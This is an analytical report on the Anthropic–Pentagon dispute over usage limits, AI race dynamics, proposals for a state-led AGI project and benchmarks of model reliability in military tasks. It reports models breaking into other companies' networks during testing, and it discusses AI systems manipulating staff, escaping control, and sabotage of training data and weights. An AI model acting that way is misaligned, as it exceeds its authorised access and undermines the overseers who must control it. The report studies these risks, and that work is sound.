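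| Search for possible spies | Allowed if government lawyers consider it lawful | Probably allowed, because it has a foreign intelligence purpose | Open to argument over "intentionally" | Open to argument over "mass" |

For the activist, OpenAI's amended wording is stricter than Anthropic's limit, although it was OpenAI that accepted the Pentagon's clause. How much the wording protects the activist depends on its opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws." Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, observes that the phrase could either reinforce the prohibition or make it conditional. She thinks the structure of the published text suggests the second reading, in which the ban extends only as far as laws that the Pentagon itself interprets. If so, the government could defend profiling the whole city by arguing that it bought the records legally.

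The sentence about commercial data gives OpenAI a good answer. The government can already buy such data legally, so a promise not to track Americans with it would achieve very little if it covered only illegal tracking. A court might well read the clause OpenAI's way. The company also says the contract holds the Pentagon to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", even if the government later loosens them. Tillipman replies that outsiders cannot assess this without the full agreement.

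The search for spies is harder to judge under either company's terms. The office would say it was looking for foreign agents and that any names of innocent Americans were a by-product. Tillipman warns that without a definition of domestic surveillance, the word "intentionally" could leave the prohibition with no effect. She suggests a definition that covers results the user could have foreseen. Anthropic's limit has a similar gap, because the search examines a million people but may identify only twenty.

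Who interprets the rules in such a dispute may matter more than how they are worded. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. Under OpenAI's contract, the government interprets the law first and acts on its interpretation, and a developer that disagrees would probably wait months or years for a hearing.

### Who should set the conditions

Employees of Anthropic's competitors made the case for developers. MLex's *OpenAI, Google workers back Anthropic's US challenge to risk designation* (2026) reports that 37 engineers, scientists and researchers signed a friend-of-the-court brief, which lets people outside a lawsuit present arguments to the judges. They included Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, and signed in a personal capacity.

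The employees' central paragraph is quoted in a blog post misleadingly titled *Legal Brief by OpenAI in support of Anthropic* (2026). They argued that the United States has no comprehensive law on how military and intelligence agencies may use AI at home, and no enforceable standard for when an autonomous weapon may choose and attack a target. Until it has both, they wrote, the limits that developers impose on AI systems are "a vital safeguard against their catastrophic misuse". The blogger agreed that these rules are missing but thought the answer was to pass laws, since developers would only be imposing their own views.

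The employees know how these models fail and can measure, for example, how often one misidentifies a target, so their opinion on autonomous weapons has some authority. Their opinion on surveillance has much less, because engineering gives them no special expertise in how closely a government should watch its citizens.

Some employees wanted their own companies to adopt the same limits. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly 900 people at the two companies signed a letter urging their leaders to refuse domestic mass surveillance and autonomous lethal targeting. *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports a similar appeal from unions and other groups representing workers at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI,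 resigned over the company's Pentagon deal, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

Others who share these worries want legislators to set the limits. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, objects to a defence secretary and a chief executive settling such questions by bargaining. He asks readers who side with Anthropic to imagine a different president in 2029 and a developer, such as xAI, that refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Those readers would presumably want the government to be free to drop that supplier. He also argues that a statute, unlike one company's refusal, binds every supplier and outlasts a change of president.

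Daniel Castro reaches a similar conclusion in ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* (2026), arguing that neither executive pressure nor private contracts should decide the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Congress, however, had set few rules. Rozenshtein found some reporting requirements but nothing substantive on which military uses of AI are allowed. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI action plan, agrees in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* that passing a law is the proper way to make new policy. But he thinks people who want a result soon, rather than in fifteen years, have largely stopped expecting one from Congress.

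A military could also set conditions for itself and its suppliers. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* recommends that governments write their legal and policy aims into contracts as technical requirements. States that have joined the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions must already review whether a new weapon is lawful. A purchasing requirement can take effect earlier, while engineers are still designing the system. A ministry could, for instance, require every supplier to include a step where an officer approves each target.

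Setting conditions through procurement would work better for reliability than for limiting surveillance. Soldiers suffer when a weapon fails, so their commanders have good reason to demand tests, although a commander in a hurry may skip them. An agency that wants to watch citizens has little reason to restrict its own surveillance. In early 2026, American officials were using procurement to remove limits on AI, for civilian agencies as well as the armed forces. According to Tillipman, the General Services Administration, which manages purchasing for civilian agencies, proposed a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing to perform analyses because of a supplier's own policies.

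So different people may need to set the two limits. Developers and the military could settle the reliability limit together, since developers know the model and the military knows the task. Surveillance concerns the rights of people who are outside both the contract and the chain of command, so their representatives have the best claim to decide that limit.

### Anthropic's unlikely supporters in court

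Several of Anthropic's supporters in court did not want companies to write such limits. Ball thinks the military should probably not agree to terms like Anthropic's, and that private firms should not try to set them. He accepts technical limits, such as a manufacturer certifying a fighter jet to fly only in certain conditions. He thinks Anthropic's position on weapons partly resembles these, but that its terms as a whole look more like policy. Ball nevertheless appears in Anthropic's list of people and groups who filed on its side, as does Rozenshtein.

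They objected to the punishment. Ball argued that the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract, announced that it would not accept policy limits, and written a procurement rule to keep such limits out of classified AI contracts, including those between contractors and their suppliers. Ball's alternative would have given the Pentagon nearly everything it wanted without treating an American company like an arm of a hostile state.

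The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) took a similar approach. The foundation backed Anthropic because it thought the record did not show that the Pentagon had made the findings and followed the steps Congress requires. It asked the judges to rule "in a way that preserves lawful Pentagon power", a position that a supporter of unlimited military use could also hold.

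Business groups had a commercial interest. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) explained that for more than thirty years Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where they can, and that firms usually sell these on commercial terms. The associations argued that excluding a firm over such terms endangers this arrangement. They added that contractors had used Claude to write code throughout their products and often could not tell which lines came from it. Microsoft (2026) filed its own brief supporting Anthropic in California, although by May it had itself accepted "any lawful use" or similar terms.

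The list of supporters is therefore weak evidence for the two limits. The American Civil Liberties Union and the employees of rival developers wanted restraints on surveillance, but many others were defending fair procedure, free speech or their members' contracts, and would presumably have defended a supplier with quite different terms.

### Respectability and the private veto

People who oppose military AI suspect that a short list of forbidden uses makes the remaining ones look acceptable. An article in Small Wars Journal called Anthropic's refusal to allow autonomous targeting and domestic spying "risk management dressed as moral philosophy". Anthropic's limits still permit much of what the critics dislike. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, was generating proposed targets in the American campaign against Iran. Proposing targets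 for a person to approve does not breach a ban on weapons that act alone. The surveillance limit covers only Americans, and Amodei explicitly supports lawful intelligence work abroad.

He can reply that he never claimed to oppose war. If democracies may defend themselves, they may look for targets and study their enemies, and a developer that helps them has nothing to hide. There is also a reason to treat domestic surveillance separately, because a government that spies on its own voters can weaken the people who are supposed to remove it from office, a danger distinct from any wrong it does to foreigners by spying on them. This argument supports the limit on surveillance better than the limit on weapons, where a hurried officer might approve whatever the model proposes.

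The Pentagon gave up a model its officials had praised in order to be rid of Anthropic's limits, which suggests that the limits required some sacrifice from the company. A critic could argue that they required none, citing Anthropic's assurance that they had not held the military back. Amodei has made the same kind of accusation against OpenAI, calling its approach to its agreement "safety theater", according to Nolan.

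The Pentagon objects that conditions give private firms a veto. In *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, Wildeford calls the principle behind this objection "entirely defensible" and recalls that when Google left Project Maven, analysts did not get the help they had expected with huge volumes of drone footage, and some programmes had to start over. Officials concluded that Silicon Valley would leave when the politics became awkward.

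Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* answers that the Pentagon signed a contract containing these terms, and should not have done so if it was unwilling to be bound by them. Ball adds that the Trump administration reviewed the limits when it expanded the deal in July 2025, and that defence contracts often restrict use, for example by naming countries where a system may not operate.

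These replies are convincing as long as another supplier will sell without the limits, but less so if the employees who wrote to their own companies get what they asked for. Rozenshtein says that a limit kept by one developer barely constrains the Pentagon. If every leading developer kept it, it would work like a law that no one had voted for. That outcome did not look close in March, when Altman told OpenAI's staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions", and predicted that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would offer the government whatever it wanted.

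The employees' brief defends company limits as a substitute for missing public law, which suggests a compromise. On that reasoning, a developer could write its surveillance clause to expire when Congress passes a rule on the subject, even one looser than the developer would like, and so give up any permanent say over policy. The Pentagon would still be bound by the clause until Congress acted, and Hegseth was unwilling to accept it even for the length of a contract.

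## Does state sponsorship make a race to general AI safer or more dangerous?

Officials who want faster military adoption of AI describe a race that the United States must win. Many people who fear general AI think the race itself is the danger, because competitors in a hurry may neglect safety. State sponsorship could add money and hostility to the race. It could also put rival companies under one authority that is able to slow down.

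### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) mathematically models the safety risks of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works properly, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

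A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the others. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability, µ, is large, skill matters more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

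Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose two teams, with µ and enmity both equal to 1, start at complete safety, and one considers cutting its safety level by 0.01. Winning is worth 1 to it and losing is worth nothing, so raising its chance of winning by one percentage point gains it 0.01. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra 1 percent risk of disaster, which reduces its expected value by 0.005. The gain is larger than the reduction, so the team makes the cut, and the other team has the same incentive. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because it is more likely to end in disaster. At a safety level of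 0.5, the gain from another cut has fallen to 0.005, the same as the reduction, and both teams stop. Whichever team wins then has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster.

With µ still at 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
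| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In each row, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When everyone can see everyone else's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, that level is only 0.3.

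More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. The percentages show how changes in the race affect the danger, but they are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or the importance of skill (µ) for real developers.

### What a military sponsor would change

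Military sponsorship would probably raise enmity. A company that loses the race may be able to license or copy the winner's product, but a defence ministry may regard a hostile state's success as a threat to its country's survival. Some officials might even consider a rival's success worse than a disaster, a possibility the model excludes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that governments would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

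State sponsorship could reduce the number of teams if a government merged its own companies, but it might also add one if another government started a national project in response. Suppose five companies with an enmity of 0.5 become two national projects with an enmity of 1. The risk falls from 60 to 50 percent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 72 to 67 percent if each team knows only its own. If every team knows every team's capability, the risk stays at 67 percent. The greater hostility cancels most or all of the benefit of having fewer teams.

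Military secrecy would hide each side's progress from the other but not from itself. In the table, this secrecy leaves the risk unchanged at an enmity of 1 and raises it at 0.5. It lowers the risk only when µ is larger, so that skill matters more. Armed forces also employ spies, who undo the secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. Sponsors have less influence over µ, which depends mostly on the technology.

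A project sponsored by several states could reduce both enmity and the number of teams. *Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes one modeled on the International Space Station. Countries would contribute resources to a special United Nations agency, which would build the world's first and only general AI. Hendrycks and colleagues say policymakers have shown less interest in joint projects than in a national one.

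### The case for a state-led project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in his June 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness". He expected general AI to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. He wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). He concluded that the United States and its allies had to build it first.

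Aschenbrenner wanted the government involved partly because he thought private laboratories could not protect their models' weights from Chinese spies. Weights are the very large set of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights.

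Rivals can also learn from a model without stealing its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. A state project that sold nothing to the public would prevent this kind of extraction but would also give up the revenue that now pays for much of the research.

Aschenbrenner's other reason was caution. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could use part of its lead for safety work at the most dangerous stage. He thought Washington could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. The racing model partly supports him, since a leader with a larger lead chooses a higher safety level. But in the model the lead must also grow as enmity grows, and a project meant to secure military dominance would probably make rivals more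 hostile.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, issued its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" general AI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the rules that put defence orders ahead of others. Both measures would speed up the work, and neither includes a safety requirement.

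Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected in *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race* (2024) that the commission had relied on "threadbare evidence".

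In a later reply, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on what happens after the United States takes the lead. China must not attack first, and Washington must then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without doing unacceptable harm. The American government must also want to use its lead for safety. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy is evidence against that last assumption, because it ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment.

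### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of those who want to race but argue that these premises count against racing. The premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to ensure their own survival. An advantage is decisive only if it arrives too suddenly for others to catch up and removes their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

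If the United States started a state-sponsored project to build general AI, China and Russia would see a threat to their survival and would have reason to stop it before it succeeded. A full nuclear attack would be suicidal, but a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, by hackers or conventional missiles, might seem less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the players who fell behind regularly started a direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence of how real governments would act, but it shows that people placed in that position think of attacking.

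The United States could escape this danger in three ways, but Katzke and Futerman argue that each undermines the case for racing. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then they would not be racing and the United States would not need to beat them. The United States might hide the project, but the construction, electricity use and supply chains would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but only if the race were so close that nobody had a lead to use for safety work. Spying creates a similar problem, because the American lead disappears if China can steal the research, and China has a stronger reason to attack if it cannot.

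Even a project that escaped attack could lose control of its system. The sudden leap in capability that makes the advantage decisive would leave little time to develop methods of control. A system able to defeat every army could also defeat its makers. If its makers did keep control, a few people would hold enormous power over their own country, creating the risk of a coup described earlier.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the other state does.

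With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman therefore think even inspections that are far from perfect could make an agreement possible. But this conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. Defence planners may regard being left behind as far worse than a race that both sides survive. If being left behind is worth −20 instead of 0, a state should hold back only if it is at least about 72 percent sure its rival will too. And if a government values winning alone above mutual restraint, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

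The paper includes an example in which racing is rational. The United States believes its own project has a 10 percent chance of ending in loss of control, and that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. Katzke and Futerman would answer that the way to change this decision is to lower the 20 percent through an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could bring states to a moratorium.

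Hendrycks and colleagues are less hopeful. They say armies want the dangerous capabilities that a pause would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of secret work. Katzke and Futerman reply that a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres and would look different from civilian AI. That difference is harder to believe in now that companies build such data centres for commercial models. If general AI comes from a series of products, an inspector might find no clear point at which an ordinary model became part of a forbidden project.

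### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues, including a former chief executive of Google, also oppose a state-led project. They imagine the US government using the Defense Production Act to send AI chips to a compound in the American desert, where top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals, would try to build superintelligence. The compound would be easy to spot by satellite and within reach of missiles. China would have reason to stop the project whether it expected the US to succeed or to lose control of the AI, because success would leave China at America's mercy and a loss of control would endanger everyone.

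China would also have many ways to interfere. Its spies could find out what the project was doing, and insiders or hackers could then corrupt the training data or the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment, as a precedent. If covert methods failed, China could openly hack the power supply or cooling systems, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centre. Putting the computers deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It also wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

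Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that any state that seeks a monopoly on superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. To make this deterrence stable, they want states to agree on which actions count as escalation, build data centres away from cities and accept inspections. They also recommend AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in military command.

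Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue against the proposal in "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that it needs changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that hacking would be enough to stop a project, and find it hard to imagine either nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues think that if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly, the other might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

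Hendrycks and colleagues favour covert sabotage because faults are common in training and a victim may not recognise an attack. That helps to avoid a war, but a government that blames its failed training run on a software bug has no new reason to fear its rival. Open attacks would send a clearer warning but would also be more likely to start a war.

The risk of sabotage is an argument against any project that seems close to dominance, including a private one. China would have little reason to spare a company's data centre if the Pentagon could use the resulting model for any lawful purpose. A state-led project would still attract more suspicion, because the government would already have announced its aim.

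### Whether general AI would decide a war

Both the case for racing and much of the case against it assume that the winner could overpower everyone else. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an analysis for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) argues that general AI would give an army real advantages, but smaller ones than that assumption implies.

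Weisiger first considers how much general AI could help a military by making better decisions. Opponents in war avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. French and British generals could have surrounded the German army that defeated France in 1940 if they had recognised its plan sooner, even though the plan now looks like genius. General AI might find the best gamble available, but the gamble could still fail. Better planning also would not remove a well-prepared defence, and even the least deadly way through one might kill many people.

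Faster decisions would help too, but enemies adapt. In Ukraine, both sides countered drones with jamming and simple nets. An army that relied on AI-controlled machines would lose many of them and could fight only as fast as its factories replaced them. Nuclear weapons would still deter an attack on a country's vital interests, because nobody could be sure of destroying them all. A battlefield victory also might not bring political success. The United States had ample military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted.

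Weisiger considers cyberwar the most plausible exception, but he argues that even there AI has no reliable way into systems cut off from outside networks. Some attacks may still get through. Stuxnet, for example, is widely believed to have reached isolated machines in Iran on removable drives. An attacker that found many such openings at once could do great damage and still leave the enemy able to defend itself.

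Hendrycks and colleagues list possible inventions that would undermine Weisiger's conclusion, including sensors that reveal every submarine, a way to find every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence that lets nothing through. Any of these could weaken a rival's nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to work even against superintelligence, but they reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable.

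The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. Weisiger writes about general AI. Katzke and Futerman focus on superintelligence because it makes the clearest case for a decisive advantage, and accept that general AI might help a state mainly by spreading through its economy. A country that came second could then stay competitive by adopting the technology quickly. According to Rendall and colleagues, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that spying could make any lead short-lived.

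If Weisiger is right, the United States has less reason to race and China has less reason to attack. An uncontrolled AI would still be dangerous, since it could do enormous harm without being able to win a war for its owner. Weisiger also warns that military AI could destabilise relations between states if leaders believe exaggerated claims about what it can do.

### What the Manhattan Project shows

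The Manhattan Project shows that a democratic government can build a new kind of weapon very quickly when it thinks its survival is at stake. Hendrycks and colleagues put the project's cost at 0.4 percent of US economic output. The project also shows that military control does not guarantee secrecy, because Soviet spies obtained key information about the bomb.

Exaggerated fear of a rival gave the Manhattan Project much of its urgency. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several of its scientists later believed that poor estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious than it should have been. Germany surrendered two months before the first test in July 1945, but the project continued. A government that misjudges China's progress in AI could also proceed with too little caution, and an agency whose budget depends on the race would have little reason to correct the misjudgment.

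The atomic bomb project also provides an example of caution. Some scientists feared that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory, asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton chose three in a million. The test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to meet a similar standard. But the physicists could estimate their risk from known physical laws, while nobody has an established way to calculate the chance that a new AI system will escape control.

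Scientists had little power over how the government used the bomb. Four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which advised the president on nuclear policy, but they were not full members and could not block a decision. Other project scientists wrote a report and a petition opposing the bomb's use on Japan, but neither succeeded.

The comparison between the Manhattan Project and a project to build general AI has serious gaps. The government directed the bomb project from an early stage and was its only customer, whereas companies already own the leading AI models and sell them to the public. Unlike a bomb, an advanced AI system could also act on its own. Even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons is a poor argument for racing. It lasted only four years, until the first Soviet test in 1949, and during that time the United States could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. Ramamoorthy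 and Yampolskiy stress the arms race that followed, in which other powerful states sought the same destructive capability.

### Safety conditions for a state-led project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks what would reduce the danger if the American government ran such a project, without taking a position on whether it should. She mainly recommends that the project's leaders keep checking whether they can control smarter systems and be ready to give up the race if they cannot. She proposes seven safety features, most of them based on existing institutions.

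| Feature | What it would require | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Technical staff report dangerous capabilities, with an urgent channel to the president and a protected way to dissent | CRITIC, the government's system for urgent intelligence warnings |
| Emergency pauses | Staff can stop training, and work resumes only after the project shows that it is safe | The cord that lets any Toyota worker stop a production line |
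| Independent board | Civilian experts can refuse permission to train or use a model | The boards that oversee American nuclear facilities |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Special inspectors general for particular federal programmes |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | A separate office tracks rivals and prepares for theft, threats of war or an internal coup | The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
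| Verification research | A national laboratory develops ways to check an international agreement | A joint American and Soviet test-monitoring experiment in 1988 |
| Limits on automated research | The board sets limits on how much AI may speed up its own development | No close precedent |

Any member of the technical staff could order an immediate halt to a training run. One designated colleague would carry out the order, and would stay away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. A pause of more than an hour would need approval from senior staff, and the board would decide whether to extend it. The project would also stop at fixed points, for example before it used a new model for its own research. Its engineers would then have to present a safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable) and win approval from a supermajority of the board.

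Congress would give the board its powers by law, so these conditions would be much stronger than a company's voluntary promises. A single project could also set one standard for everyone. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was overtaking it. Merging the American companies would remove that excuse at home, though the government could still cite competition with China as a reason to hurry.

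She concedes that strict conditions would probably stop the project at some point, because nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for models far more powerful than today's. She thinks the project should accept the delay, but a government that started it to beat China would find a long pause very hard to tolerate. If her design follows the nuclear boards, the president would nominate the members and the Senate would confirm them. A president who believed China was months from success could appoint more compliant experts or ask Congress to weaken the law.

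She partly anticipates this in her plan. The office that estimates Chinese progress would be separate from the engineers, who might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. If the board ordered a pause over a serious danger, the government would tell China, show it evidence if possible and propose an agreement. This would test whether the government cared more about safety or its lead.

The Pentagon could get some of these safeguards without a state-led project by requiring its current suppliers to report dangerous capabilities, protect employees who object and accept outside audits. Hegseth's "Barrier Removal Board", however, is meant to remove requirements.

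### American policy in late 2026

Two years after the commission's recommendation, the United States still relies mainly on private companies. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that they did not yet see secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race.

The US government's language is more competitive than some of its decisions. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet his administration allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government fully committed to winning a race would be unlikely to do.

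It is also unclear whether China is racing toward superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think its public statements and actions do not obviously suggest that it is. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They warn that American preparations could still persuade China to start racing. But China's government does support its AI industry. The House Homeland Security Committee describes the spread of cheap Chinese models with downloadable weights as a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make other countries dependent on them.

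The committee's first group of recommendations is to "Build the American Alternative". Unlike the Manhattan Project, this kind of state sponsorship would help American companies compete for customers instead of merging them to pursue superintelligence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) also covers the wider "AI tech stack", the layers of technology that AI depends on.

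The Pentagon now buys from several competing companies and describes the contest as a race. In the racing model, this adds risk because it keeps the number of teams high and may increase enmity between them. There is also no single authority that can order all the teams to pause. The advantage is that no single project controls all the best systems, which makes it harder for a small group to use them to seize power.

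## Are today's models reliable enough for military work?

The Pentagon already uses frontier models, so their failure rate matters whoever wins the race to general AI. Amodei's case for a limit on autonomous weapons weakens as models become more reliable. People who want military use without a developer's limits assume that officers can judge when to trust a model. Reliability matters least to the argument for keeping militaries out altogether, because better models would not resolve objections of conscience and could make an AI-enabled coup easier.

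The same model, with the same error rate, can be good enough for one military job and dangerous in another.

| Task | A typical error | Chance of catching it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | A misquoted rule or a wrong figure in a supply request | Good, because a clerk can check the source |
| Intelligence analysis | An invented link between two people, or a missed one | Fair, if a second analyst has the time and the original reports |
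| Cyber operations | Damage to a network that nobody meant to attack | Poor once the operation has started |
| Target selection | A strike on civilians | Only before the strike |
| Advice in a crisis | A recommendation that provokes the other side | Poor, because leaders cannot test the alternative |

### Paperwork and intelligence analysis

For *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot how armed forces might use language models, then assessed its answers. They concluded that the models' ability to summarise and draft text suits many military applications. They based this conclusion on expert judgement and did not measure how often a model gets such work wrong.

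*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on American military doctrine and defence news, with 973 multiple-choice questions and 2,638 open ones. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered 92 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On the open questions, which another AI model graded, it averaged 72 out of 100. GPT-5 had screened the questions and removed those whose answers it marked wrong, which probably raised its score. Five practitioners from a defence company checked 400 of the remaining questions and found them acceptable.

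A clerk who can look up the manual can tolerate a model that misstates doctrine 8 percent of the time. Intelligence analysts have a harder job, because their sources are incomplete and some are lying. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) imitated these conditions by deleting between 20 and 80 percent of the sentences in descriptions of battles, or by replacing facts with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources. It reports a "catastrophic" drop in performance as information disappeared. People would also decide badly with only a fifth of the facts, so an analyst mainly needs to know whether the model warns its user when information is missing.

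### Cyber operations

An AI agent used in a cyber operation must stay within its orders as well as break into networks. A skilled agent that breaks into an enemy's network may cause an international incident if it then breaks into a neutral country's hospital without being asked. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing, according to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry.

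More capable models still have this problem, and may do more damage when they disobey orders. In defensive work, mistakes are easier to catch before they do harm, because an engineer can examine a flaw that a model reports in the military's own software and test the repair before installing it.

### Target selection

Li and colleagues also tested whether models choose sensible and lawful military actions. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked nine models what to do. Experts in military law wrote checklists covering problems such as human shields, protected buildings and proportionality. Proportionality is the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. The compliance score is the share of checklist items that a model's recommendations passed. A separate score from 0 to 1 measures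 the quality of the decision, including choice of targets and timing.

| Models | Legal compliance | Decision quality in open country | Decision quality in cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 89% | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Three large open models | 76–82% | 0.79–0.85 | 0.59–0.64 |
| Three small models | 31–39% | 0.33–0.39 | 0.11–0.16 |

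Every model did worse in cities, where civilians and protected buildings are close to the fighting. The strongest models mostly failed on difficult judgements of proportionality, while the small ones often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning their legal protection. Models that recognised a legal constraint were much more likely to respect it, and those that could reason step by step before answering committed fewer violations. This suggests that making a model list the legal constraints before it recommends anything would be a practical safeguard.

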